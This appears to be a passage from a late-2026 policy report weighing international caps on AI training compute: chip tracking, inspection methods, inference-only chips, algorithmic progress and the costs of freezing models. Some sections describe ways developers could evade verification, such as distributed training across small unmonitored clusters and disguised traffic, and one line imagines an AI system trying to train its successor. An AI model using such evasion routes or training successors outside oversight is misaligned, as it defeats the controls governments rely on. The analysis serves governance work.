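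*The Closing Window* (2026), a study of how governments could lose the ability to restrain AI, concludes that new chips are much easier to track than old ones. *How to Catch a GPU* describes how few companies are involved in making advanced chips. TSMC, in Taiwan, makes almost all advanced processors and dominates the packaging that joins them to their memory. Three firms make that memory. The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the extreme ultraviolet machines that print the finest circuits, and shipping each machine takes 20 trucks and three cargo planes. A secret factory for leading AI chips is infeasible today, and governments could shut down any known factory that refused inspectors.

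This may not last. *The Closing Window* mentions a possible new way to make AI chips without enormous factories, though it calls this speculative. China is also trying to build its own complete supply chain. Fithian says China can make the second-best type of printing machine but still depends on foreign parts.

Once governments have found the chips, they have to make sure nobody moves them. Inspectors could immediately start visiting data centres, counting chips and installing cameras. A less intrusive method would have each chip answer signals from servers in known places. No signal travels faster than light, so a chip that replies within 10 milliseconds must be within 1,500 kilometres of the server. This would reveal only the chip's rough location. However, chips would probably need better protection against tampering before a rival government could trust their replies.

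### Why the limit is sixteen chips

Scher and colleagues would forbid anyone to keep more than 16 H100-equivalents together outside a monitored site. An H100-equivalent is the computing capacity of one H100 chip, so fewer than 16 newer, faster chips would reach the limit. In 2025, 16 H100s cost about $500,000.

The figure makes sense in light of the treaty's two compute limits, 10^22 FLOP for approval and 10^24 for prohibition. At 8-bit precision an H100 has a peak speed of about 2 × 10^15 FLOP/s, and a well-run group of chips might average 50% of that:

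16 × 2 × 10^15 × 0.5 = 1.6 × 10^16 FLOP/s

10^22 ÷ (1.6 × 10^16) ≈ 625,000 seconds, or about a week

10^24 ÷ (1.6 × 10^16) ≈ 62.5 million seconds, or about two years

So the limit would not stop a small group from training a model that should have had approval, which would take little more than a week. But it would make a run at the cap so slow that hardly anyone would attempt it. Using 16-bit arithmetic, which many developers prefer for accuracy, would roughly double the time for either run.

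A higher cap would let inspectors ignore much bigger groups of chips. The table shows how many H100s would take two years to reach each cap, under the same assumptions.

| Cap (FLOP) | H100s that reach it in two years | Cost at 2025 prices |
|---|---|---|
| 10^24 | 16 | $500,000 |
| 10^25 | 160 | $5 million |
| 10^27 | 16,000 | $500 million |

Under Aguirre's cap of 10^27, governments could leave almost every university and ordinary business alone. The draft treaty would require a university department with 20 H100s to move some of them to a monitored site, even if it used them only to study the weather. The treaty's cap, the strictest, would put inspectors in many more places. All these figures depend on training methods staying the same and on small groups of chips being unable to usefully train a model together over the internet.

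### Telling training from inference

Under a cap, most chips in monitored sites would be running existing models for customers. Inspectors would have to make sure that those chips were not also training new models.

Training a model and running it to answer questions use much the same arithmetic, and Scher and Thiergart doubt that inspectors could tell the two apart by electricity use alone if a government was trying to mislead them. The flow of data between chips is a better clue. In ordinary large-scale training, each group of chips works on different examples and then shares its corrections to the model's parameters with the other groups. For a model with 70 billion parameters, one full set of corrections at two bytes each comes to 140 gigabytes, and the chips exchange a new set after every batch of examples. An answer of 1,000 tokens is about 4 kilobytes of text, so a single exchange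 of corrections moves as much data as about 35 million answers.

Scher and Thiergart suggest exploiting this difference by putting chips in groups of, say, 128, with fast connections inside each group and very slow ones to the outside. Each group could run a model to answer questions, but the groups could not efficiently train a large model together. This would need only minor changes to existing technology, and inspectors would not have to read any code. In the version of the draft treaty on the If Anyone Builds It website, *Article VII* lets the inspecting agency limit the speed of connections between chips. The method becomes weaker as developers learn to train with less communication between chips.

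Inspectors could also repeat a sample of the work in the register and see whether they got the same results. If the owner had faked 300 entries, inspectors who repeated a random 1% of all entries would have about a 95% chance of picking at least one fake. But the owner would have to hand over the code and data for the sampled work, so inspectors would have to repeat it on computers that both governments trusted not to leak. Scher and Thiergart call that "a tall order".

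A third possibility is to attach a tamper-proof processor to each AI chip to record or restrict what it does. In November 2024, Scher and Thiergart thought that engineers could design and test one version within two years and then fit it to existing chips, though they expected most verification methods to take years of research. The two years have passed, and the tools are still not ready. Fithian says they will probably take some time to become fully reliable. In an interview with Shapira, *“AI Chernobyl” Will Scare Trump and Xi To Order An Immediate Pause*, Jeremie Harris, a co-founder of the security consultancy Gladstone AI, said that the technology to verify a Chinese halt with confidence does not exist today.

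*Article VII* requires owners to switch off chips if the agency cannot be confident that the chips are not training a model, and inspectors must keep checking that they stay off. This crude method would let governments enforce a cap before the better tools arrived, but they would lose the use of some chips. The hospitals and banks that relied on those chips would have to find capacity elsewhere.

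None of these methods requires an inspector to know why a customer asked a question, but enforcing the draft treaty's ban on certain AI research would. A capable model can help invent better training methods while running only inference, so inspectors would need to know what people were using it for. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) considers automatic filters to detect such work, much like those AI companies already use to detect misuse. Adding research to the list of forbidden uses would be fairly easy, but proving to foreign inspectors that the filters covered virtually every relevant group of chips would be much harder, because inference needs relatively few chips.

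### What exceptions do to inspections

If a cap has no exceptions, inspectors who find a run above the limit have found a violation, whatever the model is for. If the cap has an exception for medicine, they also have to determine the model's purpose. The hospitals' diagnostic model, at 3 × 10^24 FLOP, would use the same kinds of chips for the same length of time as a general-purpose model of that size. To tell them apart, inspectors would have to examine the data, confirm that the chips were using only that data, and perhaps test the finished model. Scher and Thiergart warn that even a government allowed to test another country's model would struggle to be sure it had been given the right one, and that the tests themselves are immature.

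An exception also makes a large group of training chips less suspicious. If an intelligence agency discovers such a group at work, the owner can say the exception covers it, and the agency has to find out whether that is true. Without an exception, the agency could assume a violation. In the talk *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, Scher acknowledges how hard it is to tell benign AI activities from dangerous ones.

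Some researchers would accept far more intrusive inspections in exchange for more precise rules. AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* proposes "Whole-Lab Inspection", in which American and Chinese inspectors would walk around the leading AI companies and read their internal messages, work logs and code. Inspectors could then check compliance with rules that can't be verified by counting chips, such as a ban on letting AI do AI research without human direction or a limit on post-training. The inspections would use monitoring systems the companies already have, so they might be possible sooner than checks that need new hardware.

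Checking what each model is for would expose each company's methods to officials from a rival country. Vaynman and Volpe pointed to this problem when they predicted that treaties on military AI would fail. A cap without exceptions would expose less, because inspectors could do most of their work without reading code. Each exception reduces that advantage, and the draft treaty reduces it further by requiring developers to hand over their code and data for every run above 10^22 FLOP.

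### A pause built into the chips

In October 2026 the Working Group on AI Pause Feasibility, a group of more than two dozen researchers led by Fithian and the Berkeley philosopher Wesley Holliday, proposed a "hardwired pause". Factories would stop making chips that can train advanced models and would make inference-only chips instead. Over time, governments would also remove most or all of the old training chips from use.

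An inference-only chip omits or restricts operations that training needs and specialises in those that inference needs. Designers could make it run only approved models or, at the extreme, build one model's parameters into the circuits. Companies already make chips designed for a single model, but few customers want them because a better model soon appears. Eichengreen (an economist at Berkeley), Fithian and Holliday argue in Mint that a pause would make such chips a better investment, since the models would stay current for longer.

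These chips would be of little use to a thief, or to an AI system trying to train its successor. Inspectors would eventually have much less need to tell training from inference, since few chips could do both. But factories would need time to switch over, and until they had replaced the old chips, governments would still have to use the methods already described to check what those chips were doing.

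The proposal's central assumption, quoted in Weinberg (2026), *Is a “Hardwired Pause” of AI Possible?*, is that world leaders would prefer a pause if they could be confident that others were pausing too, or that they would detect cheating reasonably soon. The group says a pause of at least a decade would be feasible in that case. The Mint article says it could last "a decade or more", depending partly on how quickly training becomes more efficient. The article also assumes a fairly complete count of existing chips and strict monitoring of the factories. It warns that American and Chinese leaders may lack the patience to keep an agreement going, and that companies whose models were approved could become monopolists unless governments regulated them.

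They are confident that governments would detect cheating because the runs they want to stop are so large. Fithian estimates that training GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's leading model in September 2026, took more than 100,000 chips between four and six months. Even if those chips were no faster than H100s, five months at half their peak 8-bit speed would come to about 1.3 × 10^27 FLOP. Someone secretly trying to go well beyond today's best models would have to occupy hundreds of thousands of chips for months or years while pretending to use them for something else. A run of 10^24 FLOP would be much harder to detect, so the group's optimism does not apply to the draft treaty's cap.

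Stopping production also keeps cheating from getting faster as countries add chips, which a cap alone would not do. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) uses game theory to model a pause between the United States and China, in which each government weighs what it could gain by secretly moving ahead against what it would lose if the agreement collapsed. If both countries keep adding chips for permitted uses, a cheat needs less and less time to get ahead, and cooperation eventually stops being worthwhile. In one example, that happens after about 19 months. Halving the cost of monitoring extends cooperation to almost 32 months, and doubling it prevents cooperation from the start. These figures depend on the model's assumed payoffs and are not forecasts, but even 32 months is well short of the five-year pause the paper uses as its test case. Replacing training chips with inference-only ones would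 remove the growth that shortens the agreement in this model.

Changing the chips would be harder on small projects than a cap is. If training chips became scarce, a project like the weather model GraphCast, which needed only 32 chips, could struggle to get them, and so could hospitals that wanted to fine-tune an existing model.

The group proposes "scientific preserves", internationally governed sites where researchers could still use training chips for work they declared openly. Someone would have to decide which projects to admit, so this proposal also requires judging purpose, but only at a few sites. Everywhere else, inspectors would only have to check the type of chip. Deciding which models an inference-only chip may run would also require officials or an agreed safety standard, but those models would be finished and could be tested.

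### Who has to take part

A government can enforce a cap at home with its own inspectors, courts and tax records, and needs no treaty. But other countries may carry on. Scher and colleagues estimate that an American pause would gain about six months. That is much less time than they think safety research needs, and less than Scher and Thiergart allowed for developing even one promising verification device. An American ban would probably have lost most of its effect before anyone could use such a device to check a Chinese ban.

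A unilateral American pause might still be useful as an opening move. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, wants AI research and development to pause as soon as possible, partly to show China that the United States is serious, followed by an all-out attempt to negotiate an international slowdown. If that failed and China seemed determined to race, American companies would resume as slowly as they could without falling behind. Holliday also thinks that a unilateral pause might get China interested, though the group's ten-year plan needs both countries.

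A company could also pause on its own. In *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses*, the AI researcher Irving (2026) defends a plan in which one leading laboratory stops training more capable models, moves its staff to safety research and products, and resumes training if nobody follows. The company could define its own pause without waiting for a common rule, which would avoid much of the argument over what to count. Irving admits that it would have to use ambiguous evidence, which companies seldom like to act on, to judge whether others were following.

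It is more doubtful that other countries could force a superpower to stop. Taiwan, South Korea, the Netherlands and Germany have companies that the chip industry cannot easily replace, so their governments could slow an unwilling country down considerably. But Fithian thinks imposing a pause on a superpower would be much harder than reaching an agreement with it. A country that had not joined would have no reason to admit inspectors, so the others would have to rely on intelligence agencies.

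On 12 September 2026 Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, called on the whole industry to slow down, and executives at OpenAI, SpaceX and Microsoft supported some kind of slowdown. Neither the US nor the Chinese government appears to have been interested. According to the L.A. Times' *Talk of AI pause slams Nvidia, AMD and Intel* (2026), President Trump dismissed the risks, described a "SICK conspiracy" against AI and data centres, and said the United States had to stay ahead of China. He also said existing laws already ban companies from creating dangerous technologies. The evidence on China's position is second-hand. Nautilus reports that both governments have refused to slow AI through regulation, and Parekh (2026), in *‘All Together Now’ in AI*, sums up their response to Amodei as "Washington and Beijing pass".

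Amodei was not asking for a cap. In a second essay at the end of November, he called stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because he thinks authoritarian states must not be the first to build powerful AI. Lifland replies that making superintelligence safe will take many years, far longer than the American lead over China. If Lifland is right, even a country that only wants to slow down needs an agreement with its main rival and a way to check compliance.

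Jeremie Harris does not expect a treaty, because the US Senate would have to ratify it. He thinks Trump and China's president, Xi Jinping, are more likely to make a deal between themselves after an AI accident that kills many people. They would then want to stop the most dangerous work within days. Unless engineers had finished better tools by then, the two leaders would have to rely on inspectors, cameras and switched-off chips.

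## How long would a cap hold as training becomes more efficient?

Even if inspectors enforced it perfectly, a cap on the number of operations in a training run would weaken over the years, because developers keep finding ways to train equally capable models with less compute. Researchers call this algorithmic progress, which includes better model designs, training procedures and data.

How long a cap would hold depends on the speed of algorithmic progress, and published estimates vary widely. *The Closing Window*, by Peter Barnett of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), gives a range of 3 to 60 times per year. This means that reaching the same capability takes between a third and a sixtieth of the compute it took a year earlier.

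### Why the estimates run from 3 to 60

The low figure comes from Ho and colleagues, who in 2024 analysed hundreds of language models from 2012 to 2023. They looked only at pre-training and found that the compute needed for a given capability fell about threefold a year. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, which also relies on a 2024 study, gives a range of two- to sixfold a year.

The high figure comes from MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), by Aaron Scher, the first-named author of the draft treaty. Scher used models from 2023 to 2025 and their scores on a combined index of tests. For each score, he drew a line through the models that had reached it with less compute than any earlier model, to estimate how fast the compute needed fell. The median fall was 16-fold a year, and an average using weights that Scher chose was 60-fold. He forecast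 a fall of about 20-fold for the following year, with an 80% chance that it would be between 2-fold and 200-fold.

Part of the gap exists because Scher included post-training, which Ho and colleagues left out. His method may also overstate progress. Developers increasingly train models to do well on popular tests, some test questions leak into the training data, and reasoning models score higher partly because they use more inference. Rohin Shah, a research scientist at Google DeepMind, agreed that threefold was too low for this kind of progress but questioned Scher's estimate. When *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) compared individual models directly, it found yearly falls ranging from 2-fold to 400-fold, with a median of about 10-fold. The comparison used little data, and the paper called the method "quite unreliable".

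Developers passed 10^24 FLOP years ago, so how long a cap at that size would hold depends on how fast small runs catch up with abilities that larger runs have already produced. Scher's estimate comes closer to measuring this than a figure for pre-training alone does. But in the years he studied, developers could train small models to copy ever larger ones, which a worldwide cap would prevent. The rate under a cap could therefore be well below 60, and perhaps below 10.

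### What three years would do to the strictest cap

If the compute required for a given capability falls by a factor of g each year, then after t years a run at the cap is worth

equivalent compute at today's efficiency = cap × g^t

To hold capability constant, a government would have to divide the cap by g^t. The table shows both calculations for the draft treaty's cap of 10^24 FLOP. The last column shows how long it would take a legal run to match a run of 10^27 FLOP at today's efficiency, roughly the outside estimate for Anthropic's Mythos 5.

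| Yearly gain in efficiency | What a legal run is worth after three years (FLOP) | Cap that would hold capability constant (FLOP) | Years until a legal run is worth 10^27 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2-fold | 8 × 10^24 | 1.3 × 10^23 | 10 |
| 3-fold | 2.7 × 10^25 | 3.7 × 10^22 | 6.3 |
| 10-fold | 10^27 | 10^21 | 3 |
| 20-fold | 8 × 10^27 | 1.3 × 10^20 | 2.3 |
| 60-fold | 2.2 × 10^29 | 4.6 × 10^18 | 1.7 |

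If training efficiency tripled each year, a run within the cap three years from now would match one using today's methods and slightly more compute than OpenAI is thought to have used for GPT-4. Today's methods already get much more out of that compute than OpenAI could in 2023. If efficiency rose tenfold each year, a run within the cap could by then produce a model about as capable as the best of 2026.

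A government could keep lowering the cap, as Yudkowsky proposed in 2023, but that would also block narrow models that had become no more dangerous. At 3.7 × 10^22 FLOP, the cap would forbid a new run the size of the protein model xTrimoPGLM-100B, and perhaps one the size of AlphaFold 3. At 10^21 FLOP, it would probably forbid one the size of the weather model GraphCast. Some improvements in training efficiency would let scientists train these narrow models with less compute, but others, such as better ways of choosing text from the internet, wouldn't help a weather model.

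Inspectors would also have to watch smaller groups of chips. Sixteen H100s, the most that the draft treaty allows outside monitored sites, need about two years to perform 10^24 operations. If training efficiency tripled every year, after three years they could match that run in about four weeks, or in 17 hours if it rose tenfold every year. Barnett expects control based on compute to fail eventually, for example once a single consumer graphics chip could train a dangerous model.

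### Would a cap slow the progress that undermines it?

The table assumes that algorithmic progress would continue at the same pace under a cap. There is some evidence that it would slow down, because certain improvements save more compute in larger runs.

The scaling law loss ≈ E + A × C^(−b), where C is training compute, helps explain why. A method that lowers A saves the same share of compute in runs of every size, while one that raises b saves a larger share in larger runs because it makes loss fall faster as compute grows.

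Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, looked for both kinds. They trained small language models, removed one modern improvement at a time, and measured how much more compute the model then needed to reach the same error. Most improvements reduced the compute needed by less than a factor of two. They then compared the Transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models, with an older design called the LSTM. The LSTM needed about 8 times as much compute as the Transformer to reach one level of error, and 29 times as much to reach a lower one. Extrapolating to 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP, a typical size for a notable model in 2023, they estimated that an early Transformer had about a 350-fold advantage over the LSTM.

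When Gundlach and colleagues added a better rule for dividing compute between a larger model and more training data, they could account for most of the progress that Ho and colleagues had measured. The Transformer and this rule made up 88% of the gains in their reconstruction, measured on a logarithmic scale. If their reconstruction is right, much of the apparent yearly progress came from using a few good ideas in ever larger runs, and a cap would end that part. Gundlach and colleagues conclude that limits on compute, including legal ones, may substantially slow algorithmic progress. However, their largest model had only 29 million parameters, so their conclusion rests on a long extrapolation, and they did not study reasoning models or anything else introduced after 2023.

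Large experiments may also be needed to discover improvements. *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities*, published by Epoch AI, reports that the biggest past advances took large amounts of compute to develop and validate. Gundlach and colleagues write that an idea that works well only at scale can look unimpressive in a small trial, so researchers may drop it too early.

But a cap of 10^24 FLOP still leaves room for fairly large experiments. It is about 77 times the compute at which Gundlach and colleagues find those enormous gains, so researchers under the cap could have found and used all of them. In 2017, Google's researchers trained the larger version of the original Transformer in three and a half days on eight chips. The discoveries that the cap would prevent are largely improvements that work only above 10^24 FLOP, which developers could not legally use while it lasted.

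A cap would also change what developers try to discover. A company can now get ahead of a rival by paying for a larger run. If the law forbids that, better methods become the main way to compete, and the company can move spare engineers and chips to finding them. No study has measured whether this incentive would outweigh the loss of large experiments. Progress would most plausibly slow but not stop. Even if efficiency only doubled each year, after ten years a legal run would match a 10^27 FLOP run that used today's methods. According to the paper proposing the draft treaty, the ban may have to last for decades.

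Governments could not rely on a fixed timetable for lowering the cap either. In the reconstruction by Gundlach and colleagues, the switch to the Transformer alone accounts for 72% of the efficiency gains, so progress seems to come in rare leaps separated by slow years. A cap that fell by two thirds every year would be needlessly strict in most years and far too loose just after a leap. Officials would have to keep testing what models trained under the cap could do, although supporters favored a numerical cap partly because it avoided relying on such tests.

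### Many small clusters, or a new kind of AI

Another threat to a cap is distributed training, in which groups of chips in different places train one model together over the internet. This doesn't change the number of operations, so a run above the cap would still be illegal, but it might go undetected. A hundred groups of 16 H100s, each small enough to escape monitoring, would reach 10^24 FLOP in about a week if coordinating over the internet didn't slow them down. The chips would have cost about $50 million at 2025 prices.

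Groups of computers training a model together usually exchange corrections after every batch of examples, which requires sending too much data for most internet connections. Newer methods let each group work alone for many batches before sharing anything. Exchanging corrections once every hundred batches would reduce the data sent to about a hundredth. Barnett points out that leading companies and smaller teams continue to publish research on these methods, and that volunteers' computers used them to train a 72-billion-parameter model over the internet in 2026.

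Governments could respond by limiting the memory of unmonitored groups of chips, because in the usual methods each group must hold its own copy of the model. They could also lower the limit on chips, ask internet providers to look for suspicious traffic, or leave the search to intelligence agencies. Barnett warns that skilled developers might disguise their traffic. A lower chip limit would bring inspectors into more universities and small businesses.

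A new kind of AI that needed far less training would be worse for a cap, because it could make the cap obsolete. Barnett calls this more speculative and sees no sharp boundary between such a breakthrough and ordinary progress. Models that gain ability by thinking for longer are already a partial example, though dangerous amounts of inference might still require data centres large enough for inspectors to monitor.

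### Limiting research as well as training

Proposals for a long ban usually limit research as well as training. Barnett thinks governments would probably need some restrictions on research to restrain AI for more than a few months. Scher and colleagues argue that without such restrictions, better algorithms would keep making models more capable even if training compute did not increase, and that some research could defeat the methods inspectors use to check compliance. Barnett adds that more efficient training would let developers work on groups of chips too small to monitor. Governments also cannot take back an idea once researchers know it, and *The Closing Window* lists algorithmic progress among the developments that are almost impossible to reverse.

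Scher and colleagues say their restrictions are "narrowly targeted" at research that advances towards superintelligence or would undermine the agreement. Barnett likewise wants to restrict mainly work that raises general capabilities, so that people can keep benefiting from safer kinds of AI. For example, a doctor could still study how well an existing model reads heart scans. But Scher and colleagues expect that the restrictions might expand later.

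Inspectors would track researchers, interview them regularly about their work and listen to whistleblowers. Few people can currently improve the leading models, so a government would struggle to recruit the best of them into a secret programme without anyone noticing. But researchers could move to a country that refused to cooperate. A government that kept inspectors out of its classified laboratories would arouse suspicion whether or not it was hiding anything.

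### Which ideas count as general?

An inspector can count the operations in a training run, but research has no equivalent unit. Restricting research requires someone to decide which ideas would make AI more capable in general and which would serve only a narrow use or make existing models safer.

The rule for dividing compute between model size and training data shows why this can be difficult. Researchers found it by carefully comparing training runs of different sizes, without needing a new chip or model design. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that by 2023 it reduced the compute needed for training by a factor of 3.7. Biologists with the harmless aim of training a protein model on a small budget could discover a similar rule by accident, and it might work just as well for a chatbot.

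Officials would find it hard to decide whether to suppress the paper by Gundlach and colleagues. Governments considering a cap need to know whether limits on compute slow algorithmic progress, and the paper is some of the best evidence they have. But developers can also learn from it which kinds of improvement help most in large runs. Officials who suppressed it would be hiding evidence about whether their own policy works.

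Drafters could try to write a research rule that, like the cap, ignores purpose. It might forbid any method that cuts the compute needed for a given general ability by more than, say, 20%. But somebody would have to try a method to find out whether it was forbidden, and by then they would have done the research. The measured saving would also depend on the size of the trial and the method chosen for comparison. Gundlach and colleagues show that the same series of increasingly large models can appear to gain 63% in efficiency every year when compared with LSTMs, but nothing when compared with ordinary Transformers.

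Restricting research therefore gives up part of the purpose-blind ideal. Officials would have to judge whether an idea was likely to improve AI in general, though not whether a project would do more good than harm or whether its leaders were honest. Experts would often agree on the answer. But the effects of an untested idea are at least as hard to predict as those of an untrained model, and when experts disagreed, researchers could not tell beforehand whether they were breaking the law, as developers can from a compute total.

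A government could avoid most of these judgements by keeping the ban short. If training efficiency triples each year, it rises only 1.7-fold in six months, and even a 60-fold yearly gain comes to about 8-fold. Without limits on research, a longer ban would have to keep lowering its cap, which would increasingly hinder narrow scientific work.

### When AI does the research

Interviews with researchers are less useful if AI systems do much of the research. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is the most detailed outside study of how much of the research AI systems do. METR, a nonprofit, spent eleven weeks examining Anthropic's internal data, including results from unreleased models, and interviewing employees.

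METR estimated that the pace had doubled relative to the period between March 2024 and October 2025. The true figure could be as low as 1.3 times or as high as 3, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. It attributes roughly 80% of the acceleration to Anthropic's use of AI, though it considers that number very uncertain.

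If AI progress doubled in pace, a rough calculation suggests that a legal run of 10^24 FLOP could match today's 10^27 in less than two years. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* says that compute for the largest models has grown about fivefold a year. If efficiency had been growing threefold, the effective size of a run would have grown 15-fold a year. Progress at twice that pace would mean 225-fold growth (15 × 15). With compute still growing fivefold, efficiency would have to improve 45-fold a year (225 ÷ 5). At METR's lower figure of 1.3 times the earlier pace, efficiency would improve about sevenfold a year, and the legal run would take about three and a half years to catch up. The calculation assumes that test scores rise by equal amounts each time effective compute is multiplied by the same number, which is only approximately true.

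The acceleration may be smaller than it appears. The index METR used covers tasks that are easy to check, so it may overstate the improvement, and progress in the earlier period may have been unusually slow. Some of the acceleration also predates the heavy use of AI in research. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found strong evidence of faster progress on three of four measures by April and attributed it to reasoning models. In informal polls, Anthropic's employees reported that the latest internal model made them about 12 times as productive, but METR treated the polls as very weak evidence.

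For now, people still direct the work and AI mostly acts as a research assistant, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. A cap on training would leave those assistants running, with plenty of room for small experiments. At half their peak 8-bit speed, 10,000 H100s could do about 86 runs a day of just under 10^22 FLOP, the size at which the draft treaty begins to require approval. If the most important discoveries need larger trials, progress would slow. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, by thezvi, quotes METR as seeing no significant bottleneck in the next twelve months, including in compute for experiments. But METR was not confident about this, and it was studying a company that could run experiments of any size it could afford.

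Anthropic has already had to make the kind of decision that a research restriction would require of officials. It kept most of the evidence that METR found most informative out of the public report. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), its co-founder Sam McCandlish said that the details were commercially sensitive and might give others "a roadmap" for going faster. He accepted that removing them made METR's work harder to check. The details could help the public judge a danger but could also help a competitor increase it, and Anthropic had a commercial interest in the decision about what to publish.

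Scher and colleagues want to stop AI development before any system can automate AI research. In late 2025 they cited independent experts whose median forecasts for reaching that point ranged from 2028 to 2033. There may be less time than that. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR thought Anthropic's July models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold, though it agreed with the company that the catastrophic risk from them was low. Barnett warns that restrictions on human researchers will be far less effective once models can do the research themselves. Governments would then have to rely on monitoring what people use existing models for.

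## What would be lost by stopping general-purpose models at their present level?

A strict training cap would leave people with the models they already have. Under the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues, a doctor who asks a chatbot about drug interactions today could keep asking it for decades, but the company behind the chatbot could not train a more capable successor.

The treaty's limit of 10^24 FLOP would hold general-purpose models at their 2026 level until training methods improved a great deal. The largest known runs used 500 to 1,000 times as much compute, so new models trained within the limit would at first be worse than existing ones. Much less would be lost under a cap of 10^27 FLOP. Companies could keep training models as large as today's biggest, using better methods each year, so general-purpose models would continue to improve.

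Models also go out of date. One trained in 2026 has no information about a drug approved in 2028. Users can partly solve this by giving the model relevant documents along with a question. Developers could also update an existing model within the treaty's limit of 10^23 FLOP for further training. For a very large model that uses a trillion parameters for each token, that limit allows training on about 17 billion tokens. A million medical papers of 8,000 tokens each come to 8 billion, so developers could keep even that model fairly current. The pause in the Sanders-Casar bill would prevent such updates because it forbids any fine-tuning of advanced models.

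### Benefits still spreading from existing models

*Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, a Federal Reserve staff paper by Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026), found that most American firms use AI lightly or not at all, and that its effects on productivity and jobs have been small so far. Those firms could still adopt existing models under a freeze, but some may be holding back because these models aren't good enough for the work. Epoch AI reports in *Our latest work* that it tried six leading models on its own staff's tasks in November 2026, and that none met the standard it expects of an employee.

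Scientists are further along. *AI in Science* (Codreanu, Imas and colleagues, 2026) surveyed more than 600 scientists, who said that AI saved them nearly seven hours a week on average and that they put most of that time back into research. These are the scientists' own estimates, and the study was led by Google, which sells AI. *Science at the Frontier* (Liao, Shan and Chatterji, 2026), a study for OpenAI, looked at what 1,819 academics typed into ChatGPT and found that reading and writing made up more than half of the average scientist's use. Present models already do this work, so a freeze would not take away the hours saved.

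A freeze might not slow science much at first. The scientists surveyed by Codreanu and colleagues reported a growing backlog of untested hypotheses and said they spent a lot of time checking AI output. A laboratory with more ideas than it can test gains little from a model that produces ideas faster. It would gain from a model that made fewer mistakes, because its staff would have less to check. Reducing those mistakes might well require a better general-purpose model.

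The benefits also spread as AI gets cheaper, and a freeze would do more damage to that spread. *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Roodman and Bye, 2026) estimates that the cost of reaching a given test score has fallen about 13-fold a year. In January 2025, OpenAI's o3 could score 75% on a PhD-level science exam for about 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later, GPT-5.6 Luna matched that score for 0.04 cents a question.

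However, Luna was a new model, and much of the fall in price probably came from new models like it. Under a strict cap, prices would fall mainly because of cheaper chips and better software for running old models. Roodman and Bye found that the price of AI fell six times as fast as the price of computing, which implies that computing gets about 1.5-fold cheaper each year. They also found that prices fall more slowly for older levels of performance, at 4.7-fold a year once a level is two years old, and under a cap every level would eventually be old. A task that costs $100 today would cost about 5 cents in three years if prices kept falling 13-fold a year, about $1 if they fell 4.7-fold a year, and $28 if only computing got cheaper.

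Something similar applies to models that people can run at home. Epoch AI found in 2025 that the best open models able to run on a consumer graphics card were no more than a year behind the frontier. Training such a model with 30 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens of text would take 2.7 × 10^24 FLOP, nearly three times the treaty's limit. A cap of 10^24 would therefore slow the spread of existing abilities, especially to people who can't pay much for them, while a cap of 10^25 would not affect most of that spread.

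### Benefits from narrow models

Nearly all narrow models fall below every proposed cap, and some already help patients. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity* (Gommers et al., 2026) reports a randomised trial of AI-supported breast screening among about 106,000 Swedish women. Radiologists using AI found 80.5% of cancers at screening, while pairs of radiologists without it found 73.8%, and the AI group had no more false alarms. Cancers diagnosed between screenings were 12% less common in the AI group, but the difference was not statistically significant, so the trial does not settle whether AI-supported screening left women better off.

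If most of AI's medical benefits came from systems like this, a cap would do patients little harm, but Codreanu and colleagues give a reason to doubt it. They catalogued more than 2,600 specialised models and found that scientists use them about as much as they use coding assistants, and that scientists use general and specialised models for different parts of the same research. A biologist might have a protein model predict a structure, then have a language model write the code that analyses it. They call the two complements, which in economics means that having more of one makes the other more valuable. If so, a freeze on language models would reduce what biologists could get from future protein models. But their main evidence is that the two do different jobs, which doesn't show that a better language model would make a protein model much more useful.

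Anthony Aguirre, who proposes the 10^27 cap, hopes people could get most of what they want from AI through tools that are narrow or unable to act on their own. The philosopher Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic but writes in a personal capacity, agrees that there may be many such tools. But he suspects people would lose more by giving up the more general systems than Aguirre hopes.

### What only better general-purpose models could add

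The clearest evidence that newer general-purpose models can do new things comes from mathematics. In October 2026 OpenAI released an AI proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, a claim from 2002 about which problems computers cannot solve even approximately in a reasonable time. *The Mathocalypse* (Aaronson, 2026) quotes a specialist who had worked on the conjecture for years as saying that the proof uses a completely new construction. In November OpenAI released an AI solution to one of the main open problems in linear programming, the mathematics behind many schedules and delivery routes (Huiberts, 2026, *The poly Hirsch conjecture is solved! And strongly poly LP!*). Neither result is likely to make deliveries cheaper soon, since methods that are efficient in theory are often slow in practice, but both show that general-purpose models can now contribute ideas that experts had spent decades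 looking for.

A freeze in December 2026 would leave this ability in place, because the models that produced the proofs already exist. People would lose whatever the next few generations of models could do. Nobody can list those abilities, so one can only point to the trend. On Epoch AI's index, which combines many tests, the best models have gained 14 points a year since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024, compared with 6 a year for models that do not reason at length.

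The largest hopes for more capable models are medical. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, expects that a safe superintelligence could cure all diseases and reverse ageing. This is speculative, and he accepts that systems just short of superintelligence would probably not lower death rates quickly, because new treatments need clinical trials and then years to reach most of the world.

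These potential benefits are the hardest to preserve through exceptions. A government can exempt a model that reads mammograms without allowing anything dangerous. But if curing Alzheimer's disease required a system that could reason about any subject and run its own research, that system would also be the kind that supporters of a cap fear. Officials would have to accept the danger or give up the cure, even if they could judge the developer's intentions perfectly.

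### If the 2023 pause had never ended

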